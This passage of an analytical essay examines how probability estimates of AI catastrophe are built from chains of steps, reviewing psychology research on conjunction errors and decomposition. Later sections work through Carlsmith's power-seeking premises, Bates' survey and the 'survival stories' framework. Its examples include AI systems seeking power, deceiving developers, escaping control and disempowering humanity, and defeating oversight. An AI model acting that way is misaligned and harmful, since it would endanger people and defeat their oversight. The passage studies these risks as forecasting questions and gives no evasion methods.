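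Another commenter worried less about this fallacy than about people who are too sure of badly thought-out models. But being underconfident about each step in a chain can make people overconfident about the result. A forecaster who gives each of ten steps a 70% chance sounds modest, yet the product is 2.8%, or about 97% confidence that the event won't happen.

Adding up many alternative routes to catastrophe can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose ten mutually exclusive routes each deserve 1%, for a total of 10%. A forecaster who dislikes very small numbers might give each 3%, which raises the total to 30%. People seldom add up such lists explicitly. They more often say that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, which leaves the impression that the total must be large.

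Multiplying many steps can also exaggerate danger when the final outcome is survival. Someone might argue that humanity will survive only if AI developers solve twenty problems, and give each a 95% chance of being solved. Multiplying these chances gives a 36% chance of survival and a 64% chance of disaster. If the problems have similar solutions, or if the same competent institutions would handle most of them, solving one makes solving the others more likely, and the chance of survival is higher than 36%. Anyone who rejects a long chain of steps to catastrophe because of the multiple-stage fallacy should be equally suspicious of this argument.

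### Judging a sequence as a whole

Without a chain to multiply, people tend to overestimate the probability that every one of several events will happen. Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) tested this by having people choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman describe the choices using bags of coloured marbles:

| Event | Bag | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one red marble | 50% red | 50% |
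| Draw red seven times in a row, returning the marble each time | 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries, returning the marble each time | 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven tries. In both cases they chose the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman thought people started from the chance of red on each try, which was 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, and didn't adjust it enough for the number of tries.

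They argued that this causes trouble outside the laboratory. A plan usually succeeds only if many things go right, so people are too optimistic about it. A nuclear reactor can fail if any essential component does, so people underestimate the danger. Both errors could make someone too relaxed about AI. But someone who overestimates the chance that a whole sequence of events will happen would also overestimate the chance of a takeover story in which seven things must go right for the AI.

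The error is large even in very simple problems. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed paid volunteers sets of three spinners, each partly black, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The right answers were 12.5%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The probability for a set can't be higher than that of its least likely spinner. Across four versions of the task, only 22% of the volunteers kept within this limit for all 12 sets, and 27% exceeded it on at least ten.

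One version stated the three probabilities instead of using spinners. Of its 36 volunteers, 16 mostly obeyed the rule and 16 mostly broke it, so misjudging the size of the black areas can't explain the result. Even the volunteers who mostly obeyed the rule gave sets with a 0.2% chance of winning an average estimate of at least 1%. Every group underestimated the probability of winning at least one of the 12 sets, relative to the probabilities they had given the sets individually.

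Estimates also depended on how the probability was divided among the steps. Volunteers who mostly obeyed the rule gave sets of three equal spinners about twice the probability they gave sets with one very small black area, although the products were the same. If this carries over to AI, a catastrophe that needs three moderately unlikely steps will seem more probable than one that needs two likely steps and one very unlikely one, even if both are equally likely.

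Fischhoff reports that Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, also found substantial overestimation. He cites a 1969 experiment by Slovic in which people much preferred a bet that needed four likely events to an equally good bet that needed one unlikely event. For example, four events with a 70% chance each are about as likely to all happen as one event with a 24% chance. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, and all of these led to overestimates.

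Multiplying would have given people the right answer in the marble and spinner problems, because they either knew the probability of each part or could see it. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to estimate the probability of each step themselves. Multiplying their estimates can therefore correct the error that comes from judging a sequence as a whole, but it can also introduce a new one if they underrate the steps.

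Suppose the correct probability for each of six steps is 85%, so the whole sequence has a 38% chance. A person who reads the whole sequence and starts from the likelihood of a single step might estimate its chance at 60%, which is too high. If asked about the steps one at a time, the same person might give each 75%, which multiplies to 18% and is too low.

This comparison applies to a holistic estimate of one particular sequence, not of AI catastrophe by any route. The experiments with marbles and spinners suggest that people overestimate the chance of each route that needs many steps, but underestimate the chance that at least one of many routes leads to catastrophe. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger in an estimate that covers every route.

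### From uncertain evidence to a conclusion

Psychologists have studied a related problem called multi-stage inference, where people reason from evidence to a conclusion through an uncertain intermediate step. For example, someone might read that an AI system gave false answers in a test, infer that it was trying to deceive its developers, and then infer that it has dangerous goals.

*The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examined a shortcut that can make people overconfident when they reason in several steps, which is treating the most likely intermediate answer as certain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI's false answers show deception. An AI that deceives has a 70% chance of having dangerous goals, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance. The probability that this AI has dangerous goals is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. Someone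 who assumes deception would put it at 70%. The error can grow with more uncertain stages between the evidence and the conclusion.

In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) gave 18 American soldiers 24 problems about identifying an enemy division. The soldiers received information about either the division itself or one of its battalions or companies, along with the probabilities linking these levels. With more stages between the information and the division, their estimates became more extreme relative to the correct ones. They underestimated how much each extra stage should have reduced their certainty.

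People are sometimes underconfident in these tasks, however. In Johnson (1974), *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, 22 soldiers used reports from sources of known reliability to judge which of two hypotheses was true. They were generally too cautious, and became overconfident mainly when the sources were least reliable. Johnson thought they first judged how much a report would mean if it were true, then reduced this by a fraction that depended on the source's reliability. For unreliable sources, the reduction was too small.

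Breaking the inference into stages may help. In another exercise that Johnson and Halpin describe, intelligence officers read 50 messages and judged whether an opposing force would attack, defend or withdraw. Some judged the messages step by step while a computer combined their answers. These officers tended to give a higher probability to what the opposing force actually did, and to identify it earlier, than those who worked unaided. But the researchers had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate steps, which they warned might have biased the comparison, and no one can supply such probabilities for AI catastrophe.

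If the overconfidence in these experiments occurred within a step, it would make a chain estimate too high. For example, a forecaster judging whether an AI will resist being shut down may rely on one laboratory test and forget that their interpretation of it could be wrong. Writing out that uncertainty would add another step to the chain, but it would lower the estimate for a good reason.

### Whether breaking up a question improves accuracy

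Most tests of decomposition, or breaking a question into parts, have involved estimating quantities. For example, people can estimate how much coffee a city drinks in a year by multiplying its population by the number of cups each person drinks in a year and the size of a cup. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Denniston and Gordon randomly assigned 151 people to answer either a whole problem or its parts. The results supported the idea that people answer better when they work through the parts, especially when they know little about the subject.

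In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected decomposition by multiplication to help only when the answer was both extreme and very uncertain. They first reanalysed two published studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy in nine problems that met this description but not in six that didn't. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates across 10 problems. As predicted, decomposition improved accuracy when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

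Breaking an estimate of a city's coffee consumption into steps makes it easier because people know more about the size of a cup than about the city's total. A chain estimate of AI catastrophe has the same advantage only if forecasters know more about the steps than about the outcome. They may have useful evidence on whether companies will build more capable systems, but almost none on whether a very capable system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

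Errors also behave differently in quantities and probabilities. Someone estimating a population can guess twice the right number as easily as half of it, so errors in several factors may cancel. But if the right probability for a step is 95%, an estimate can be at most five percentage points too high and as many as 95 too low. Breaking an estimate into parts may therefore work for quantities but not for long chains of likely steps.

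Decomposition can replace one bias with another. In a 1993 experiment, breaking up uncertain quantities made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. People who estimated the quantities directly tended to answer too low, while those who estimated the parts ended up too high. This is the opposite of the effect the multiple-stage fallacy would have on probabilities, and another reason not to assume that decomposition always lowers an estimate.

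Studies of forecasts give less support for decomposition. When researchers combined people's separate and conditional probabilities into forecasts of compound events, the results were no better calibrated than holistic forecasts of the same events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a review which found that few studies had compared the accuracy of decomposed forecasts against a control group that forecast holistically. The exceptions it describes involved extending a series of past figures. In one, forecasters did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately.

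The most encouraging result for probabilities comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, a 1996 paper by Kleinmuntz and co-authors. It reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. The students judged probabilities either directly or through a related event, by estimating how likely that event was and how likely the answer would be with and without it. Unlike a chain estimate, this second method includes the case where the related event doesn't happen. It gave more accurate probabilities than direct judgment, and more consistent answers when the students repeated the questionnaire.

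Applied to AI, the method might use the event that an AI system escapes its developers' control by 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives this 30%, and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, perhaps because people could still misuse AI deliberately. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.058

or 5.8%. A chain that ran only through the escape would give 3% and leave out the rest. Including both possibilities also makes the result less sensitive to mistakes. If the forecaster had put the chance of escape at 20%, the chain estimate would have fallen by a third, to 2%, but the full calculation would have fallen only to 5.2%.

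The students were answering questions about facts, and thinking about a related event may have helped them recall something relevant. But a forecaster who has no idea how likely catastrophe is after an AI escapes won't find out by writing the question as a conditional probability.

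## How random error and the answer scale shift probability estimates

Small random errors could make people underrate likely steps and overrate unlikely routes, even if no story swayed them and they did not fear sounding overconfident. This is because errors near the ends of the probability scale push answers mostly toward the middle. Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that people broadly follow the rules of probability, and that random error produces several of the biases that Tversky and Kahneman attributed to mental shortcuts.

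### Misreading remembered cases

Costello and Watts suppose that a person estimates a probability by going through remembered cases and counting those in which the event happened. For each case there is a small chance, d, of a misreading. The person may count a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy, and either mistake is equally likely. If the event happened in a share P of the remembered cases, the average estimate is

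P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d)P + d

Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 10 of them rainy, and d is 0.05. On average they count 9.5 of the rainy days and 4.5 of the 90 dry ones as rainy, so they put the chance of rain at 14%. The estimate is too high because there are more dry days than rainy ones to misread.

The average estimate differs from P by d(1 − 2P). The difference is zero when P is 50%, but approaches +d as P nears 0% and −d as P nears 100%. People therefore judge low probabilities too high and high probabilities too low, which is regression to the middle. Averaging many people's answers doesn't remove this error, because everyone's answers are biased in the same direction.

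P is the share of cases in a person's memory, which may differ from the share in the world. For AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to remember. Costello and Watts use misreading to show what any noise could do, and describe it as only one possible source. A forecaster who imagines many futures and sometimes misjudges how one would end might make similar errors, but Costello and Watts didn't test this.

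### Ten routes and six steps

The same error rate can make a list of routes add up to too much and a chain of steps multiply to too little. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by ten routes, each with a 1% chance, and no two of them can both happen. The true total is 10%. With d at 0.05, a forecaster who judges each route separately gives it an average of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.059

or 5.9%, and the ten estimates add up to 59%. If the same forecaster answers one question about catastrophe by any route, the average is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05, or 14%. In general, splitting an event into n exclusive parts raises the total above the single estimate by (n − 1)d, here nine times five percentage points. Support theory explains this kind of subadditivity by the attention that a list draws to its items, but random error can produce it even if the list reminds nobody of anything.

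Now suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The true probability is 0.95⁶, or 0.74. The forecaster's estimate for each step averages 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 0.905, and multiplying six such estimates gives 0.905⁶, or 0.55. A single estimate for the whole sequence would average 0.71, much closer to the true value.

The two examples involve events with very different probabilities. When the event is the same, the distortions are less evenly matched:

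| How the forecaster estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe | Result with d = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| One question about the whole event | 14% |
| Ten exclusive routes of 1% each, added | 59% |
| Six steps of 68% each, multiplied | 8.5% |

The chain estimate is only slightly too low because steps of 68% are fairly close to the middle of the scale. Random error therefore distorts estimates built from long lists of unlikely routes more than those built from chains of moderately likely steps.

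The value of 0.05 is invented, though Costello and Watts used 0.25 in their simulations. Their 2012 model covers only simple probabilities, but every step in a chain after the first has a conditional probability, so the chain calculations assume that people make the same errors with both kinds.

Asking about survival as well wouldn't expose the problem. A forecaster whose estimates of catastrophe average 14% would average 86% for survival, and the two add up to 100%. The medical students who judged a heart patient's chances of surviving and dying in hospital gave averages that added up to 99%, close to the 100% the model predicts.

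### Testing the model on Irish weather

Costello and Watts looked for combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. In their first experiment, 83 people estimated the chances that a random day in Ireland would be, for example, cloudy, cold, cloudy and cold, or cloudy or cold. The rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In the model, the two positive terms each add d and the two negative terms each subtract d, so the average should still be zero. The observed average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases.

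The second experiment, with 66 people, fits less well. The same combination averaged −3.90, and another that should also have been zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled them and got −0.01. But each average came from 594 values and would be more than three standard errors from zero if those values were independent. They aren't fully independent, since each person supplied nine, but the pooled figure may still hide two small failures in opposite directions.

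They also estimated each person's error rate from combinations in which the errors don't cancel. People with higher rates committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Some of that correlation may be automatic, because four of the six combinations include the estimate for "A and B". Anyone who overrates conjunctions, for whatever reason, will therefore seem to have a high error rate.

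### What the model misses

Random error can cause the conjunction fallacy because a person's estimates vary from one moment to the next, so the estimate for "A and B" is sometimes higher than the estimate for A. This should happen most often when A is unlikely, B is likely and the two tend to occur together, which is also when experiments find the most fallacies. The explanation doesn't assume that people judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype. Costello and Watts cite a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen, which found the fallacy just as often in questions about the eyes and hair of imaginary aliens, for whom people had no stereotypes.

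But if both estimates carry the same amount of error, the fallacy can't occur more than half the time on average. In the Linda problem, over 80% of people committed it. In 2012, Costello and Watts blamed confusing features of that problem. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016), they accepted that rates of 80% or more challenged their original model, and proposed an extension. They cite experiments by Fisk and Pidgeon in which the rate ranged from 10% to 85%, depending on how likely the separate events were.

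*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* explains that the model can reproduce high rates of the conjunction fallacy if complex events carry more noise. Suppose A has a 5% chance and "A and B" has a 4% chance, but the error rate is 5% for A and 10% for "A and B". The average estimates are then 9.5% for A and 13.2% for "A and B". Some such difference in noise is needed to explain the Istanbul result, where the group averages broke the conjunction rule, because the original model allows individual answers to break the rule but not long-run averages.

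Even with extra noise for conjunctions, the model does not easily explain the results of the experiment about the violinist who might be a mountaineer. People considered the umbrella more likely than the music lessons, so the model predicts more fallacies with the umbrella, but people committed far fewer. The two statements are equally complex, so a difference in noise doesn't obviously explain the result.

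The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates don't fit a single error rate either. Under the model, estimates for four outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 1 + 2d. The physicians' estimates totaled 164%, which would require d to be 0.32, and then no outcome's average could be below 32%. But they gave death during the hospital stay an average of 14%.

People also give lower estimates when a question names unlikely examples of the event, an effect that *The samplr package* lists among the systematic errors in human probability judgment. If people counted cases of the event and misread some at random, the examples would make no difference. Random error may partly explain how people judge a list of AI dangers, but it can't explain why their estimates depend on which dangers are listed.

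### Rival and successor models

Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues proposed that people estimate the probability of a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts, with more weight on the lower one. If A has a 10% chance, B has an 80% chance and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate for "A and B" is 24%. Such an average is always higher than the lower probability unless the two are equal, so the model includes random error to explain why people sometimes avoid the conjunction fallacy.

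Costello and Watts point out that the averaging model predicts a fallacy rate of at least 50%, which is too high for the problems where only 10% of people make the mistake. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* likewise finds that averaging models need extra mechanisms to match the full range of rates. But averaging also predicts a result of zero for the combination in the Irish weather experiment, so that result alone can't distinguish between the models.

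The most direct successor is the Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020). In this model, people read their mental samples correctly but have only a few of them, so they sensibly adjust their estimates towards the middle. Suppose someone draws 18 samples and adds two imaginary ones, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. The average estimate is

(18P + 1) / 20 = 0.9P + 0.05

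which is exactly what Costello and Watts's formula gives with d at 0.05. *The Bayesian Sampler* notes that the two models' average predictions are the same for most kinds of judgment. They differ for conditional probabilities, where two new experiments favoured the sampler.

If the sampler is right, each estimate in a list or chain may be a reasonable response to limited information. Someone who has only 18 samples, none of which contains a catastrophe, has good reason not to say 0%. But repeating that adjustment for each of ten routes and adding up the results inflates the total, because all ten small adjustments go in the same direction.

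### Room to err near the ends of the scale

The scale can also bias answers because it stops at 0% and 100%. Suppose the right answer is 1%, and a person's first impression is equally likely to be three percentage points too high or too low. The person can answer 4% but has to answer 0% instead of −2%, so the average answer is 2%, twice the right one. Near 100%, the limit pulls the average down instead, and a step whose right answer is 99% gets an average answer of 98%.

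A few careless answers can raise the mean a lot when most answers are near zero. If nine people give an event 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9%. No answer can be far enough below 1% to offset the 50%. The median stays at 1%, so it is more reliable when a few people answer carelessly, but it will also be too high if most people's answers are. Careless answers might explain why the mean was so much higher than the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but so could a minority with good reasons for high estimates.

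Rounding makes small probabilities harder to express. In the weather experiments, about 55% of answers were multiples of five. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.3% chance and answers in whole percentages must choose between 0%, which sounds like certainty that it won't happen, and 1%, which is more than three times their estimate.

End-of-scale effects can't explain the conjunction fallacy in general. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) points out that they matter only for extremely likely or unlikely events, and people also commit the fallacy when judging many other events. These effects are more relevant to AI catastrophe, since many forecasters put its probability near zero.

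### Percentages and "1 in X"

People have much more room to give low estimates when they think in ratios than in percentages. An answer of 1% can fall by only one percentage point, but someone writing "1 in X" can make X as large as they like. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, the two formats produced enormously different estimates.

The institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' and experts' medians in the 2022 tournament. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw about ten examples of known probabilities and then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance.

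| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). In the second set of answers, human extinction was rated less likely than the newborn becoming president.

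The Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format and introduced the low-probability examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People had also answered once already, and may have taken the examples as a hint that their first answers were too high. In comments on the institute's announcement of the tournament results, one reader thought the odds format was important because people associate "1 in X" with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another expected the examples to matter more, and suggested giving the same rare events as percentages, or common events, such as rolling a five, as odds. Randomly assigning people to one of the two original versions or these two alternatives would separate the effects of format and examples.

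The size of the drop doesn't show that the lower answers are better. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low. People may not mean their percentage answers literally either. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, before putting the chance at about 15%.

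Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered. One successful guess is weak evidence, but it illustrates how an example could help someone who has no feel for small numbers. Unlike a guess about stings, an estimate of human extinction can't be checked against a death rate.

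### Whether experts would shift as much

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. The reader who had stressed the odds format agreed that the effect would be smaller, but argued that even a thousandfold drop in superforecasters' estimates and a ten-thousandfold drop in experts', both much smaller than the public's, would greatly change the numbers that people cite as reasons to take AI risk seriously.

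The tournament provides some indirect evidence. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 1 in a million, so the percentage format did not stop them from giving tiny probabilities. Their much higher figure for 2100 was presumably deliberate, but the numbers presented to them could still have influenced it. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four were exactly 5%.

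By September 2024, the institute had not repeated the "1 in X" test with experts or superforecasters. Karger described a separate experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about unlikely events whose true frequencies are known. After a few hundred participants, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold. Later sections cover how sliders and text boxes affected answers about AI risk, and how statistical recalibration tries to correct people's answers afterward for regression to the middle.

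## Three ways of splitting AI catastrophe into steps, and the numbers they give

A forecaster can break AI catastrophe into steps in three ways. A condition chain lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. A defence chain lists safeguards that must all fail. A survival chain lists everything humanity must get right to avoid a catastrophe.

Each extra step in a condition chain or a defence chain lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe, because that estimate is the product of the steps' probabilities. An extra step in a survival chain raises it, because there the product is the probability of survival. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives 80% to every step, whether the step is a condition holding, a defence failing or humanity getting something right.

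| Number of steps | Catastrophe needs every condition to hold, or every defence to fail | Survival needs every step to go right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |

With three steps, the choice hardly matters. With ten, the same habit of saying 80% makes catastrophe look either unlikely or almost certain.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

The best-known condition chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The last column shows each of his numbers moved halfway to 100%.

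| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Halfway to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 82.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 70% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 82.5% |
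| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 70% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 97.5% |
| All six | 5% | 29% |

If the evidence supported the numbers in the last column, Carlsmith's result would be less than a fifth of the correct one, even though none of his individual estimates would look absurd. The two 40% premises would account for more than half of that error. Raising only those two to 70% would triple the result, while raising the other four halfway to 100% would almost double it. This arithmetic does not show that his numbers were too low.

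In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he gave no new values for the premises. Small increases would have been enough, because raising each of the first five values by about 15% (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the result.

Carlsmith anticipated the criticism that long chains of premises can bias estimates, including because people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true and are reluctant to give very high probabilities. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions, and he doubted that this removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also pointed out that some events really do have many requirements, and that using fewer premises can hide how many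 there are.

His estimate is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he had in mind, since it could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. His uncertainty was much larger than that adjustment. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

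### Products and direct answers from the same people

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave their own probabilities, with overall answers ranging from 0.00002% to over 77%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to a group of superforecasters. If people multiply their probabilities for the steps and answer the overall question separately, comparing the two numbers shows whether splitting the question into steps lowers their estimates.

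| Who | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Existential | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
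| Superforecasters, pooled | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Nine of the reviewers gave all six probabilities. For eight of them, the overall answer is the product or very close to it, so they probably just multiplied, and we can't tell what they would have said without the chain. The exception is Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. His overall answer was 65%, which is 21 points above his product. The question covered only catastrophes in which all six premises hold. If he answered it as worded, other routes to catastrophe can't explain the gap, so either some of his step probabilities were too low or his overall answer was too high.

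The superforecasters' overall answer was five times the product of their pooled estimates for the steps. Each number in that row pools many people's answers, and multiplying such averages can give too low a result, as the earlier example of two disagreeing experts showed. Pooling may therefore explain some or all of the gap.

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. They gave only a 40% chance that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, against his 95%. This disagreement is about what makes a future bad and has little to do with forecasting AI, but it changes the product by more than a factor of two. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential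 catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 because it covers another 130 years.

Carlsmith said the superforecasters' numbers had changed his view only somewhat. He hadn't found their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does.

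*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, a health economist, provides a better comparison. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that advanced AI is invented, and also directly estimated how likely out-of-control AI was to cause a catastrophe. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the averages for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

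These gaps are modest, and Bates took them as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But again, the products come from group averages. When Bates later multiplied each person's own answers and then averaged the results, the figure was only about 2.3%. Both that figure and the 23.2% appear to be geometric means of odds, which very small answers can lower a lot. So some respondents' steps must have multiplied to tiny numbers, although few of them can have given equally tiny direct answers. Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but it is still the clearest sign in any of these exercises that the same people give lower estimates through a condition chain than directly. It does not show which estimates were closer to the truth.

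### Uncertainty within each step

Bates mainly argued that using a single number for each step hides how low the risk probably is. To represent the disagreement among the respondents, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the probability that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times.

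Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Low draws affect the result more than high ones. If a run draws 60% for each of the first four steps and 10% for the fifth, the product is about 1%, and even 100% for the last step can't raise it. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3% and gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, while the plain mean of the same results is about 9.6%. Which one to use depends on what the spread of results represents. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a world with a 1% risk or one with a 50% risk. The probability of catastrophe is then 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, which would be a bad basis for a bet. Bates defended the geometric mean as a way of pooling different people's forecasts, and there are good arguments for using it that way. But to say that we probably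 live in a low-risk world is to treat the results as possible worlds, and the plain mean is the right one for those.

Picking each step from a different respondent also mixes the answers of optimists and pessimists. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain, and picking answers at random breaks that link. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the plain mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%. The previous sections used invented numbers to show the effect of ignoring shared assumptions, and this result shows it in real answers about AI.

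Bates acknowledged that the conclusion follows only if a catastrophe needs every step. If survival needed every step instead, the same spread of opinion would have the opposite effect. Picking one low probability would make survival unlikely whatever the other picks were, which would suggest that we probably live in a high-risk world. Bates also noted that the model assumes only one advanced AI is ever invented. If containing one system does not mean containing the next, the risk is higher than the model implies.

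### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might avoid destruction, instead of how AI might cause it. They see four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
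- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the four defences to layers of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail, with each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. They calculate this probability for several imaginary people. The figures below are the chances each person gives that each defence works.

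| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each defence fails, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Someone who gives each defence a 5% to 25% chance of working gets a chance of destruction between 32% and 81%.

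Cappelen and his co-authors think the optimist's numbers are unreasonable, because each defence has serious problems. A plateau would have to hold despite the money and talent going into AI, and a ban would need the agreement of countries racing one another. AI systems may compete with humans for resources, and oversight would have to become more reliable as systems become more powerful. They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If a plateau and a ban together have at most an 80% chance of preventing catastrophe, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of preventing it if those fail, to keep the risk below 5%.

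These percentages can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. The four defences have to last for a few thousand years, and destruction includes a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

A defence chain uses the same arithmetic as a condition chain. Carlsmith's appendix restates his six premises as ways of avoiding catastrophe, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Each is 100% minus his original number, because a 65% chance that a condition holds is the same judgment as a 35% chance that the matching defence works. The chance that all six defences fail is again about 5%.

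The wording may still change what people think about. A list of defences brings to mind ways to survive. According to support theory, this should lower the judged probability of catastrophe. Cappelen and his co-authors hope for roughly the opposite effect. They argue that sceptics can dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, but when given a list of survival stories, they have to explain how humanity will survive. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger by randomly giving people one list or the other.

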